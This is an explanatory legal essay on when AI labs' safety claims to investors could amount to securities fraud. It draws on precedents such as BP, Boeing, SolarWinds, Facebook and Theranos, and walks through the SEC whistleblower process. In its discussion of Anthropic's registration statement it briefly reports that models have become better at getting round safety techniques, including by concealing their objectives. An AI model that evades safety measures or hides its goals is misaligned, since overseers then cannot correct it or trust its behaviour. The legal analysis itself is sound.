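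But BP had often measured its progress against the Baker panel's recommendations, and Ellison let the investors challenge those statements because the recommendations gave him a standard to compare with what BP had done. The first one told executives to match their safety message with policies and actions, and the investors had plausibly alleged that BP delivered the message without the policies and actions. He added that a promise of progress can become misleading if a company repeats it until it sounds like a report on current practice. AI safety frameworks could serve the same purpose. A court could compare the claim "we have carried out the biological testing in our published framework" with the tests the framework lists, while "we are making progress on biological safety" is too vague for that comparison.

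BP made even more specific claims about oil spills. In a plan filed with its regulator, it said it could recover about 491,721 barrels a day. According to investors who sued, the Macondo well leaked about 60,000 barrels a day, and seven weeks into the spill BP was recovering only 15,000. The plan also named a wildlife expert who had died several years before BP filed it. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas found that the investors had adequately alleged that BP's claims about its capacity were false. BP objected that the investors had not alleged that the plan was "publicly disseminated", so the court could not presume that the share price reflected it. The court saw no real difference between public dissemination and the public filing the investors had alleged.

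The investors also argued that BP had lied when it said it was reducing its risks, because it had suffered so many accidents. Ellison replied that they were confusing risk with falsity, since a company in a dangerous business can have accidents while truthfully saying that it manages risk. Likewise, a whistleblower who proves that a lab's model is dangerous has not shown that the lab lied to investors. The engineer's test records are better evidence of a lie than a frightening demonstration of what the model can do.

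The investors still had to show that particular people at BP knew the truth. Stempel (2012) reported in *BP Wins Dismissal of Part of Investor Lawsuit Over Gulf Oil Spill* that claims survived against the company, its former chief executive Tony Hayward and another executive, Douglas Suttles. A second group of investors, who focused on drilling safety in the Gulf, had their whole complaint dismissed the same day, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas in *In re BP P.L.C. Securities Litigation*.

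In 2014 Ellison refused to let people who had bought BP shares before the explosion sue as a class over its safety claims, because their lawyers had no workable way to calculate what the false claims had cost all of them. Some investors might have bought the shares even if they had known the true risk. An appeals court upheld the decision in 2015. BP later paid $175 million to people who bought after the explosion, while it was understating the size of the leak. Investors who had relied on its earlier safety claims got nothing from that settlement. The Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse dates the final judgment to February 2017.

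In 2022, a New York judge similarly divided a case against the coal company Peabody Energy. According to Shearman's *Southern District Of New York Pares Claims In Putative Class Action*, he let investors pursue their claims about one mine fire but dismissed the rest, including those about the company's safety practices.

Investors have also lost lawsuits over general statements about compliance. The health insurer Cigna told investors that it had policies and procedures to comply with the rules for its Medicare business, and that it expected to keep spending significant resources on compliance. In January 2016 the government stopped it from enrolling new Medicare customers because of widespread failures, and its shares fell. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), the federal appeals court in New York upheld the dismissal of the investors' lawsuit, which it saw as an attempt to turn mismanagement into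 fraud. The court reasoned that a reasonable investor would not have taken Cigna's statements as an assurance that its procedures worked, because Cigna had said only that it had them, in passages that also stressed how complicated and uncertain the rules were.

Five years earlier, the same court had allowed a lawsuit against JinkoSolar, a Chinese maker of solar panels, to proceed. JinkoSolar had described its pollution-control equipment and its 24-hour environmental teams without saying that the equipment was failing to prevent serious pollution. The court in *Singh* distinguished the two cases because JinkoSolar's statements were more detailed. An AI company's statement that "a team of biologists tests every model before release" is closer to JinkoSolar's than to Cigna's, which "we have policies for testing our models" resembles. The statement about biologists could mislead investors if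 the team regularly ran out of time.

Investors in Hewlett-Packard sued over its code of ethics. The company's chief executive, Mark Hurd, had promoted the code publicly, but resigned in 2010 after an internal investigation found that he had broken it. The investors argued that by publishing the code, the company had implied that Hurd was following it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states, rejected this argument in 2017 because a code of ethics describes how people should behave and does not claim that they always do. SEC rules also push companies to publish such codes, so the investors' theory would have turned almost any executive's misconduct into securities fraud.

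A lab could argue that its safety framework is the same kind of document. It would probably be right about sentences such as "staff should report concerns promptly", but the argument is much weaker for a statement about what the lab has already done, such as the one in the engineer's case.

These cases do not give a perfect rule for telling vague from specific wording. Berger let investors challenge even Massey's statements that safety was its first priority and that it was an industry leader in safety, partly because the company had tied those statements to its past record and its profits. A month earlier, Ellison had rejected claims based on very similar language. Neither trial judge's ruling binds other courts, and a careful complaint would not depend on such language.

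### Reassurance after an accident

Boeing got into trouble over what it said about the 737 MAX after the aircraft's first crash, in Indonesia in October 2018. In a press release a month later, the company pointed to possible pilot error and poor maintenance, and assured the public that the aircraft was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". According to the SEC (2022), Boeing had by then concluded in an internal review that MCAS, a piece of flight-control software, posed an ongoing safety issue, and had started to redesign it.

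In March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed, in Ethiopia, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. About six weeks later Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told analysts and reporters that the company had checked again and had followed its design and certification processes exactly. The SEC found that he knew of information that called this into question.

The SEC accused Boeing and Muilenburg only of negligence, under section 17(a)(2) and (3), and neither admitted wrongdoing. Boeing paid $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million. According to its *Order Approving Plan of Distribution* (2024), the money went into a fund for investors harmed between the first misleading statement and the disclosures that corrected it in October 2019.

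"As safe as any airplane" sounds like puffery, and a court might have treated it that way if Boeing had fought the case. But the claim was much riskier than BP's statements about its priorities, because it answered a question investors were urgently asking and Boeing had a specific internal finding that suggested otherwise. Muilenburg's statement is closer to an AI safety claim, since it concerned whether the company had followed its own process. A lab would take a similar risk if, after one of its models contributed to an attack, it announced that it had "gone back and confirmed" that every test took place.

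In 2012 BP also agreed to pay the SEC $525 million over statements it made after its accident. It had told investors that up to 5,000 barrels a day were leaking, when its internal data pointed to much higher figures. The SEC did not bring a case over BP's earlier safety claims. A leak rate is easier to prove false than a claim about improving a safety culture, and investors were watching the leak rate closely by then.

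### SolarWinds and a security page for customers

Labs often publish safety claims on web pages for customers, and the best precedent for such claims comes from cybersecurity. SolarWinds, a software company, posted a "security statement" on its website in 2017, before listing its shares, and kept it there afterwards. The statement said that the company required strong passwords and limited employees' access to what they needed for their jobs. In December 2020 SolarWinds revealed that hackers had inserted malicious code into its software updates. The US government attributed the attack to Russian intelligence.

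The SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of information security, Timothy Brown, in 2023, alleging that employees had known for years that the company's access controls and passwords were poor. In July 2024 Judge Engelmayer, in New York, dismissed most of the case. He treated the company's press releases, blog posts and podcasts as puffery, and he rejected the claims about its risk warnings and its first announcements of a cyberattack. But he let the fraud claim over the company's security statement proceed against both defendants, because the statement described specific practices and investors could read it, even though SolarWinds had written it for customers.

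The ruling supports the view that a public company can commit securities fraud through a technical document aimed at readers other than investors, and a lab's system card is a similar document. The ruling does not establish that SolarWinds committed fraud, because Judge Engelmayer assumed the SEC's allegations were true. It is also less useful in a case against a private lab, whose investors may never have looked at the system card.

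In November 2025 the SEC permanently dropped the case, and SolarWinds paid nothing. The SEC said it was exercising its discretion and that the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. The dismissal left the 2024 ruling in place, but it shows that the SEC may drop a case even when it has a sound legal theory and a partial victory in court. An insider whose information had started such a case would have received no reward.

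### Facebook's hypothetical risks and Frances Haugen's complaints

Companies can also mislead investors through warnings. In its annual report for 2016, Facebook warned that its business could suffer if outsiders misused its users' data. It had known since 2015 that this had happened. A researcher had collected data on millions of users through a personality quiz and passed it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. In 2019 Facebook paid the SEC $100 million to settle charges that it had described the misuse as hypothetical when it knew it had occurred.

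Investors sued as well, and in 2023 the Ninth Circuit let them pursue this claim. Facebook argued that when it published the warning, it did not know that the misuse had harmed its business. The court answered that the warning could still mislead investors, because it presented the misuse itself as something that might never happen. The Supreme Court heard argument in November 2024 but dismissed the appeal two weeks later without deciding it. The Ninth Circuit's decision therefore stands and binds federal trial courts in California, home to most of the leading labs.

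This is among the most useful precedents for the engineer. If her lab had warned investors that "we may fail to complete safety tests before releasing a model", that warning would have had the same flaw as Facebook's after the early release, even if the model had done no damage.

Frances Haugen's case is the closest in method to reporting misstated AI safety practices to the SEC. Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, copied thousands of pages of internal research before she left the company in 2021. No general law required Facebook to make its products safe for teenagers or to remove most hate speech, so her lawyers presented these concerns as misstatements to investors. They sent the SEC at least eight complaints, each comparing the company's public statements with its internal documents.

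One of the comparisons involved hate speech. Facebook said publicly that, of the hate speech it removed, its systems found about 94 percent before any user reported it. Internally, employees estimated that the company acted on as little as 3 to 5 percent of the hate speech on the platform. Both figures could be correct, because the first is a share of what Facebook removed and the second is a share of all the hate speech on the platform. The SEC would have had to argue that the first figure was a half-truth that led investors to think Facebook caught nearly all hate speech. That argument is reasonable, but proving it is harder than proving that an injury rate is false. An AI lab could create the same problem by reporting that its safeguards stopped 94 percent of the attacks it detected.

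No SEC case based on Haugen's complaints is publicly known. The SEC investigates in private and rarely explains why it has not acted, so the lack of a known case does not show that it found her complaints weak. Her disclosures had far more visible effects through the press and Congress, where she testified in October 2021, so their overall impact does not prove that the securities route works.

### An AI safety lapse that has harmed no one

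In almost all of these cases, something public went wrong before anyone sued:

| Company | Claim at issue | What came first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massey | Injury rates, "safety first" | Mine explosion, 29 deaths | $265 million to investors |
| Vale | All dams certified as stable | Dam collapse, 270 deaths | $55.9 million to the SEC |
| Boeing | Aircraft safe, process followed | Two crashes, 346 deaths | $201 million, including the chief executive's penalty |
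| BP, before the explosion | Progress on the Baker recommendations, ability to handle spills | Well blowout, 11 deaths | Some claims survived dismissal, but no class settlement |
| Cigna | Has compliance procedures | Government sanctions | Dismissed |
| Hewlett-Packard | Code of ethics | Chief executive's resignation | Dismissed |
| SolarWinds | Passwords and access controls | Major hack | Dropped by the SEC |
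| Facebook | Data misuse "could" occur | Cambridge Analytica scandal | $100 million to the SEC, and investors' claim allowed to proceed |

The cases in the table are a biased sample. A false safety claim that never leads to an accident usually goes undetected, so it produces no lawsuit or precedent. Investors' lawyers also have little reason to sue unless the share price has fallen, because their clients must prove a loss. The pattern therefore reflects which cases people discover and consider worth bringing more than it reflects what the law forbids.

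According to the SEC, Vale began deceiving investors in 2016, while the dam was still standing. An employee who reported the fraudulent certificates in 2017 would have been describing the same violation that the SEC charged in 2022. The SEC might not have acted on such a report, but it would not have needed to wait for the dam to collapse.

The SEC has penalised a company over a claim about testing even though nobody had been hurt. In 2024 the coffee company Keurig paid the SEC $1.5 million over statements about its single-use pods. Keurig had told investors that tests with recycling facilities confirmed that the pods could be effectively recycled, but had not mentioned that two of the country's largest recycling companies had raised serious doubts and did not plan to accept them. The comparison with AI labs has limits, because the SEC charged Keurig with filing inaccurate reports, not with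 fraud, and a private lab files no such reports. The penalty was less than a hundredth of Boeing's and only $500,000 above the $1 million threshold for a whistleblower reward.

A lapse without an accident is also harder to prove in some ways. After Upper Big Branch and Deepwater Horizon, official investigators spent months collecting testimony and documents, and investors based their complaints partly on what they found. There would be no such investigation of an AI model that was released early and caused no trouble, so the SEC would depend on the engineer, at least at first. Her evidence would be simpler, though. She would need only the slide, the release date and the test log, while the investors suing BP needed hundreds of paragraphs to argue that a huge company had not really changed its safety practices.

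The lab's best argument would be that nothing happened, so the tests cannot have mattered much to investors. Courts judge what mattered to investors as of the time of the sale, not by what happened later, but without a fall in the share price, the SEC would need other evidence that investors cared. It would also have to decide that a case with no victims and no obvious losses deserved its staff's time.

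## Safety claims in private funding rounds and public offerings

Most of the companies in those cases were publicly traded, but independent AI labs have raised most of their money privately. Anthropic had raised $141 billion privately by the time it filed to go public, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A lab that has misdescribed its safety practices to investors is therefore more likely to have done so in a confidential presentation than in a public filing.

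### What the private-placement exemption covers

Section 5 of the Securities Act of 1933 forbids the sale of unregistered securities. Section 4(a)(2) exempts sales by an issuer "not involving any public offering" from that ban only, so the fraud rules still apply.

Congress did not define a public offering, so the Supreme Court did in *SEC v. Ralston Purina* (1953). It held that the exemption for private offerings covers sales to people who can fend for themselves. Ralston Purina, an animal-feed company, had sold nearly $2 million of unregistered shares to what it called key employees, among them a bakeshop foreman, a stock clerk and a stenographer. The Court rejected the company's argument that the sales were private because it had offered shares only to selected staff. The company had not shown that its employees had access to the kind of information a registration statement would contain.

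That test left companies unsure whether a particular sale qualified, and in 1982 the SEC adopted Regulation D to give them clearer rules. A company that meets the conditions of Rule 506 can be confident of its exemption. Rule 506(b), the usual choice for venture funding, bars public advertising. Rule 506(c) allows advertising if every buyer is accredited and the company takes reasonable steps to verify this.

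Private investors lack one remedy that buyers in a public offering have. Section 12(a)(2) of the 1933 Act lets buyers sue over a false prospectus without proving an intent to deceive, but the Supreme Court confined it to public offerings in *Gustafson v. Alloyd* (1995). A lab's private investors would have to prove scienter under Rule 10b-5, or turn to state law or their contract. The SEC can still use the negligence provisions of section 17(a), so it may have a case over a careless misstatement on a slide even when the investors do not.

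### Does coverage depend on a Form D?

Coverage does not depend on a filed Form D, which Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto mention in describing the SEC's programme. SEC staff do not treat filing as a condition even of the Rule 506 exemption, so a company that fails to file the form breaks a filing rule but keeps its exemption. A company can also rely directly on section 4(a)(2) instead of Regulation D, in which case it has no Form D to file. Some start-ups do this to keep a funding round out of the news. If coverage depended on the form, a lab could avoid the fraud rules by not filing it.

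The form is still worth looking up on the SEC's website. It lists the exemption claimed, the date of the first sale, the amount sold so far, the number of investors, and the names of the directors and executive officers. It has no space for safety claims. The date is the most useful item for the engineer. If the form dates the first sale to 3 May, and her records show that the lab released the model in February, she can show that the release came before the sale.

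A missing form proves little, because the lab may have relied on section 4(a)(2), filed late, or sold only to foreign buyers under Regulation S, the SEC's rule for offshore sales. Sales to foreign buyers may fall outside Rule 10b-5, which the Supreme Court limited in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010) to securities listed on US exchanges and purchases made in the United States. Within a month, Congress responded in Dodd-Frank by allowing the SEC to sue when significant steps in a fraud took place in the United States. The SEC could therefore probably still bring a case if the lab's staff in San Francisco wrote the false slide and emailed it to a sovereign wealth fund in the Gulf.

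### From the slide to the signed contract

In a large funding round, a safety claim may appear in several documents. The first is a short, promotional presentation. Serious investors then get access to a data room, an online folder of confidential papers that might include the lab's safety framework, evaluation reports and board minutes. Their lawyers send written questions, which the lab's staff answer. A technical question about biological testing may well go to the testing team, so the engineer could know what the lab told investors because she drafted the answer.

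The last document is the share purchase agreement, in which the company gives warranties. These are formal statements of fact, such as that the company complies with its published policies. An attached schedule lists exceptions to the warranties. Some agreements also contain a general warranty that nothing the company told the investors was materially false or misleading.

If a warranty is untrue, the investors can usually sue for breach of contract without showing that anyone meant to deceive them. But a breach of contract is not in itself a violation of securities law, and the investors can choose to overlook it. The warranties matter to the engineer mainly as evidence. If the schedule lists the early release, the investors were told about it before they paid, and her case is weak. If the lab warranted that it had followed its testing policy and listed no exception, it would have difficulty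 dismissing the slide as vague sales talk.

Smaller investors often buy through a fund set up for a single deal and may see only the fund manager's summary. The lab could then argue that the manager made the false statement, because under *Janus Capital v. First Derivative Traders* (2011) the maker of a statement is whoever has ultimate authority over its content. The Supreme Court limited the effect of that rule in *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019), which held that someone who knowingly passes on another person's lie to investors can be liable for taking part in a fraudulent scheme.

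Employees are investors too, because private companies usually grant them shares and options under Rule 701, another exemption from registration. A company that grants more than $10 million in a year must give recipients financial statements and a description of the risks. A large lab can easily exceed that amount, so the engineer may have her own copy of what it tells shareholders about safety. Courts have generally treated shares that a recruit negotiates for as a purchase, but they have been less willing to do so for shares that a company gives to all its staff.

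Labs also arrange tender offers, in which outside investors buy shares from employees. The lab may receive no money from such a sale, which makes section 17(a)(2) hard to use against it, but Rule 10b-5 would still cover a false slide the lab gave the buyers. The rule also protects sellers. In 2011 the SEC sued Stiefel Laboratories, a private skin-care company, for buying back shares from employees at a low price while hiding that outside investors had valued the shares much higher. The SEC put the shareholders' losses at more than $110 million.

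### Risk warnings and non-reliance clauses

Funding documents are full of warnings, which protect a company if its predictions prove wrong. Suppose a lab writes that it expects to finish testing its next model by June, and adds that its outside biologists have finished late before and may do so again. Investors could hardly complain if the tests finished in August. Courts call this the "bespeaks caution" doctrine.

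A warning does not excuse a false statement about the past, and it can itself mislead if the danger has already arrived. In 1996 a federal judge in New York compared such a warning to telling a hiking companion to watch out for a ditch while knowing that the Grand Canyon is one step ahead. A lab cannot defend the false claim that "every model completes biological-weapons tests before release" by pointing to a warning on page 40 that testing might be delayed.

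In a non-reliance clause, the investor states that it relied only on the warranties in the contract and not on any slide, email or conversation. Section 29(a) of the Exchange Act voids any agreement to waive the Act's protections, and courts disagree about whether non-reliance clauses are such waivers. In *Harsco v. Segui* (1996), the federal appeals court in New York enforced the clause against a sophisticated buyer, partly because the contract contained many detailed warranties the buyer could rely on. In *AES v. Dow Chemical* (2003), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia treated the clause as evidence against the buyer but not as an automatic bar to its claim.

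The disagreement matters much less for a report to the SEC, because the agency does not have to prove reliance. A non-reliance clause could defeat a venture fund's lawsuit over the slide but leave the SEC's case largely intact. The lab would still cite the clause to argue that the slide was immaterial, since investors who agreed to disregard it cannot have thought it important. The SEC could respond by pointing to the questions those investors asked about testing.

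### Why private investors rarely uncover a lie

A private round may have only a few dozen buyers. They sign confidentiality agreements, so they can't show the lab's test reports to an independent biologist without permission. Private shares also have no daily market price to fall on bad news. Short sellers look for false claims because they profit when a share price drops, but they have almost no way to bet against private shares.

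Investors who discover a lie often have reasons to keep quiet. Suing would damage a company they partly own, and they usually want the next investors to pay more than they did. False claims about testing are also harder to discover than false claims about whether a product works, because customers may notice a faulty product, but neither they nor investors would normally notice that a test never finished. Employees are therefore a more important source of information in private companies.

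### Theranos, Joonko and Nate

Theranos, a private company, said it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood. In 2018 the SEC alleged that Theranos had raised more than $700 million on this claim, even though its device could perform only a limited number of tests and the company ran most samples on modified commercial machines. The founder, Elizabeth Holmes, settled without admitting the allegations. According to *The First Real Test* (2026), a briefing by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that defends companies against the SEC, she paid a $500,000 penalty, returned 18.9 million shares, gave up voting control and accepted a ten-year ban on serving as a director or officer of a public company.

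The *Wall Street Journal*, not the investors, uncovered the problem in October 2015 with the help of former employees. One hedge fund that had invested about $96 million sued a year later. In January 2022, a jury convicted Holmes on four counts of defrauding investors and acquitted her on the four counts concerning patients. A separate jury convicted her deputy, Ramesh Balwani, of defrauding both groups, so fraud on patients could be proved. Still, Holmes's trial shows that a case about investors can succeed even when the jury acquits the defendant of defrauding the people her product put at risk.

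The SEC alleged that Ilit Raz of Joonko, an AI recruitment start-up, raised at least $21 million with false claims about the company's customers, revenue and use of AI. When an investor became suspicious and questioned her, the SEC alleged, she responded with fake bank statements and forged contracts. An SEC official described the case as a familiar type of fraud that used new buzzwords.

The allegations against Albert Saniger, the founder of Nate, show how a company can thwart its investors' due diligence. As Quinn Emanuel recounts, the government says the shopping app's true automation rate was "effectively zero". Saniger allegedly restricted access to the dashboard that showed this, and had contractors process investors' orders first so that the app seemed to work smoothly when investors tried it. A news article questioned Nate's use of AI in June 2022, and the company collapsed about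 a year later.

Saniger has pleaded not guilty to one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud. In the most recent rulings, the criminal court set a September 2026 deadline for pretrial motions and a conference for 5 November. The SEC's civil case moved more slowly because the agency had to serve him in Spain. Quinn Emanuel call it the first case over false claims about AI to head towards trial instead of a settlement. A judgment would be a more useful precedent than any of the earlier settlements, in which the defendants neither admitted nor denied the SEC's account.

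All three cases concern what a product could do, but the same fraud rules cover any material fact about a private company, and whether a safety test was finished is a question of fact. Materiality is harder to prove for a skipped set of tests, because the lab still has a valuable model, whereas people invested in the shopping app because it was supposed to shop automatically. Knowledge that the claim was false is also harder to infer. A founder who fakes a bank statement knows it is fake, but whoever wrote the lab's slide may never have seen the test log.

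Another private-company case is more closely related to safety. In 2023 the SEC charged the former chief executive of Stimwave, which sold an implanted device for treating pain, with defrauding investors of about $41 million. One implanted component was a piece of plastic that did nothing. She had also allegedly lied to investors that the device had approval from the Food and Drug Administration, which reviews medical devices for both safety and effectiveness. A false claim about biological-weapons tests is similar because it also leads investors to believe that the product has passed a check. However, much of the Stimwave case was about whether the product worked, and the approval was legally required, while the lab's tests were voluntary.

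No publicly known SEC case has yet turned on whether an AI developer told investors the truth about its safety testing.

### Stricter liability in a public offering

A lab that goes public is subject to section 11 of the Securities Act. If a registration statement contains a material falsehood when it takes effect, people who bought the registered shares can sue the issuer without showing that anyone was careless or intended to deceive them. In most cases they don't have to show that they read the document. The issuer isn't liable to a buyer who already knew the truth.

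Directors, underwriters (the banks that sell the offering) and the executives who signed the document can also be liable. Unlike the issuer, they have a defence if they made a reasonable investigation and reasonably believed the statement, so directors have reason to ask the testing team for its records before they sign. If the head of fundraising had copied the false slide into a registration statement by honest mistake, the lab would have almost no defence except to dispute that the claim was false or material, or that it caused the buyers' losses.

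Suppose the lab sells shares at $50. News of the unfinished tests comes out, the price falls to $38, and a buyer sues while still holding the shares. Damages start at the difference, $12 a share. If the lab proves that $7 of the fall came from a general drop in technology stocks, the buyer recovers $5 a share. On 100 million shares, that would be $500 million.

Unlike part (b) of Rule 10b-5, section 11 also covers pure omissions of material facts that the rules required the company to include in its registration statement. SEC rules require that statement to describe the main factors that make the investment risky. A lab that could lawfully have left biological testing out of a private presentation might have to discuss it in a registration statement if the gap in its testing posed a serious enough risk to the business.

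The safe harbour for forward-looking statements does not apply to an initial public offering. Congress created it in 1995 to encourage companies to publish forecasts, but a company selling shares to the public for the first time has no history of public forecasts for investors to compare with its results, and it has an incentive to exaggerate. A lab that promises in its first prospectus to finish every test before release must therefore rely on the ordinary rules for its defence, including the "bespeaks caution" doctrine.

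Investors, not the SEC, sue under section 11, but the SEC can use section 17(a) and Rule 10b-5. Before anyone buys, it can also question the company about a draft or, in a serious case, order that the registration not take effect. Quinn Emanuel describe a case in which the SEC acted after investors had bought. Kubient, an advertising-technology company, stated in its offering documents that its AI had stopped about 300 percent more advertising fraud than competing products. According to the SEC, the company had analysed no actual data, so the test behind the claim had never happened. Its former chief executive pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case and received a sentence of a year and a day.

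### Reading Anthropic's registration statement

Anthropic's October 2026 filing contains the fullest set of safety statements that an AI developer has given investors under these rules. Its risk factors take up more than twice as many pages as those of its rival SpaceX, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). The table sorts some passages from Anthropic's filing by type of statement. The last column describes the law in general, not Anthropic's conduct.

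| Kind | What Anthropic told investors | When a statement of this kind would mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research | The company's records show otherwise |
| Fact | Its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives | The company knows that the problem is much worse or much better |
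| Promise | It will publish further reports on AI-driven acceleration | It has no intention of doing so |
| Opinion | It has met a threshold for acceleration, judging by what it expects from future models | Its leaders do not believe this, or it lacks the basis that the wording implies |
| Warning | Its models may develop too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place | This has already happened |

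Some passages fit none of these rows. The founders' description of Anthropic as "a deeply values-driven organization" is an aspiration that no investor could check. The description of its governance mixes fact with statements of purpose. The cover states as fact that a trust can generally elect a majority of the directors, but it says only that the trust "is intended to operate as an independent body". The second statement would not necessarily have been false if the trustees turned out to be timid.

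Anthropic has made few firm promises about safety. Mowshowitz, a commentator who read the filing closely, concluded that Anthropic would bring in outside evaluators on its own, but would adopt the rest of its proposals for pacing AI development only if the whole industry did. Anthropic also wrote in its safety policy that it "cannot commit to following" its industry recommendations unilaterally. This candour makes later fraud claims harder to bring, because investors can't say Anthropic promised to slow down alone.

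Mowshowitz thought the filing played down the danger "quite a lot" and treated the problem of controlling AI models as a fairly ordinary one. Nolan, writing for *Fortune*, thought the same filing's risk disclosures were perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. A judge would consider the narrower question of whether a particular sentence would mislead a reasonable investor about something important.

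Anthropic revised a warning about a threshold in its safety policy for how much AI speeds up the company's own progress. In the October version, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). On 2 November, in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic added that it had "in the past not identified" such an acceleration until afterwards. Facebook got into trouble for presenting a risk as hypothetical when it had already occurred. Anthropic added the history before its registration took effect, which is what the amendment process is for, and a correction at that stage does not show that anyone meant to mislead.

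### METR's criticism and the amendment of 10 November

The threshold is met if Anthropic observes its models improving, or expects them to improve, twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and AI plausibly accounts for much of the speed-up. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

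METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw a private version of the report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how it differed from the public one. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below 2, where 2 means two years' progress in one year. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and that the public version understated the acceleration.

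In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR still agreed with Anthropic that the models the report covered posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she read METR's findings, which also covered the period after July, as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

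Anthropic said it was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, although it believed its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace. METR disclosed in its wider study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

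A disagreement of this sort is not fraud. The factor METR calculated, 1.97, is less than 2, so it does not contradict the public sentence. A challenger would have to argue that the sentence was a half-truth because it left out how close and how uncertain the estimate was, but *Omnicare* does not require a company to disclose every doubt behind an honest opinion. The challenger would also need to connect a report written for the public with a sale of shares, and people considering the public offering could read METR's criticism beforehand.

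It is unclear whether the understatement would have raised or lowered the share price. Mowshowitz describes AI that improves AI as Anthropic's core business plan. An investor who hears that the company is progressing twice as fast might worry about losing control of the models, or might offer more for the shares. The threshold could matter to investors for both reasons, but a buyer who paid too little because of an understatement would have no loss to claim.

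On 10 November Anthropic amended the filing again. Where it had earlier written that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, it now said it had determined that the threshold was met. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. A day earlier, in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had written that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going.

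Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, though the company had said it would soon publish more about acceleration. If there was none, people outside the company first learned of an important safety decision from a document written for investors. Strict liability for false registration statements may encourage this kind of disclosure, but Anthropic did not explain the timing. It also did not specify which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them. When a lab's claim depends on unpublished forecasts, ordinary investors can't tell whether the lab has described the forecasts' conclusions honestly, but an employee who has seen the forecasts can.

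In the August report, Anthropic also disclosed that its classifiers for blocking help with biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats for eleven months, until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Whether a filter was running is much easier to establish than a rate of acceleration. The lapse alone does not show that Anthropic misled investors.

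### What the SEC's enforcement director said

On 30 October 2026, four days after Anthropic filed, the SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock, told Reuters in an interview that the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures (Prentice, 2026, *US SEC’s top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*). "Our principal concern is that people are making accurate disclosures about material information," he said. Where companies fail to do so, he added, "enforcement will be present".

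The interview took place amid investors' fear of an AI bubble, heavy spending by technology companies and circular deals, in which AI companies and their suppliers finance one another. Woodcock spoke of giving investors the full picture on potential risks, but the report of the interview does not mention safety testing or name any company under investigation. In May he had described his approach as "back to basics", with a focus on fraud in offerings, accounting and disclosure. The engineer's complaint would fit that description if she presented it as a false statement in a $2 billion offering, but not if she presented it as the lab's recklessness with a dangerous model.

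## Reporting to the SEC and earning a reward

The engineer would make that complaint on Form TCR, short for "tip, complaint or referral", which she can submit on the SEC's website or on paper. She would use it to report who may have broken securities law, what they did and what evidence she has, and she must declare under penalty of perjury that her answers are true as far as she knows. Her complaint would be more useful if she quoted the sentence on the slide, gave the dates of the presentation and the early release, and identified the test records that show the gap.

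To qualify for a reward, someone who first emails an SEC lawyer must also send the form, generally within 30 days.

### From the form to the payment

The engineer can stay anonymous if a lawyer files the form for her. The lawyer must verify her identity, review the form and keep the signed original. The engineer must still give the SEC her name before it pays her. An anonymous tip sent without a lawyer can start an investigation, but it can't earn a reward. The law also restricts what SEC staff may reveal about a whistleblower's identity. Neither safeguard stops people from guessing who she is. If only five employees knew that the tests were unfinished, an SEC request for the test log might be enough for the lab to suspect her.

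SEC staff sort the tips and pass the promising ones to enforcement teams. A team that opens an investigation can subpoena the slides, the data room documents and the emails of whoever wrote the false sentence. Investigations often take years, and because they are confidential, the engineer may hear nothing for long stretches. If the evidence is strong enough, the staff ask the commissioners to approve a lawsuit or a settlement.

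The engineer has to apply for a reward even after a successful case. When the sanctions exceed $1 million, the SEC posts a notice of covered action on its website, and she or her lawyer has to watch for it. According to the SEC's *Claim an Award* page, anyone who thinks their information led to the case has 90 calendar days from the posting to apply on another form, WB-APP.

Claims staff then issue a preliminary decision, which she usually has 60 days to contest. The commissioners make the final decision, and she has 30 days to appeal to a federal court. The court can review a refusal to pay her, but not the size of an award within the legal range.

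### The four conditions for an award

The engineer must provide her information voluntarily, which here means submitting it before the SEC, Congress, another federal authority, a state attorney general or certain other regulators ask her or her lawyer about the subject. A request from one of them counts even if she is free to refuse it, but questions from the lab's own lawyers don't. If she has already volunteered the same facts to one of the other authorities, a later request from the SEC doesn't make her submission involuntary.

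Her information must also be original, meaning that it comes from her own knowledge or analysis and the SEC does not already have it from someone else. The engineer has seen the test records, so she should meet this condition. An outsider who forwards a newspaper article would not, but one who compares a lab's public documents and spots a contradiction that nobody had noticed might.

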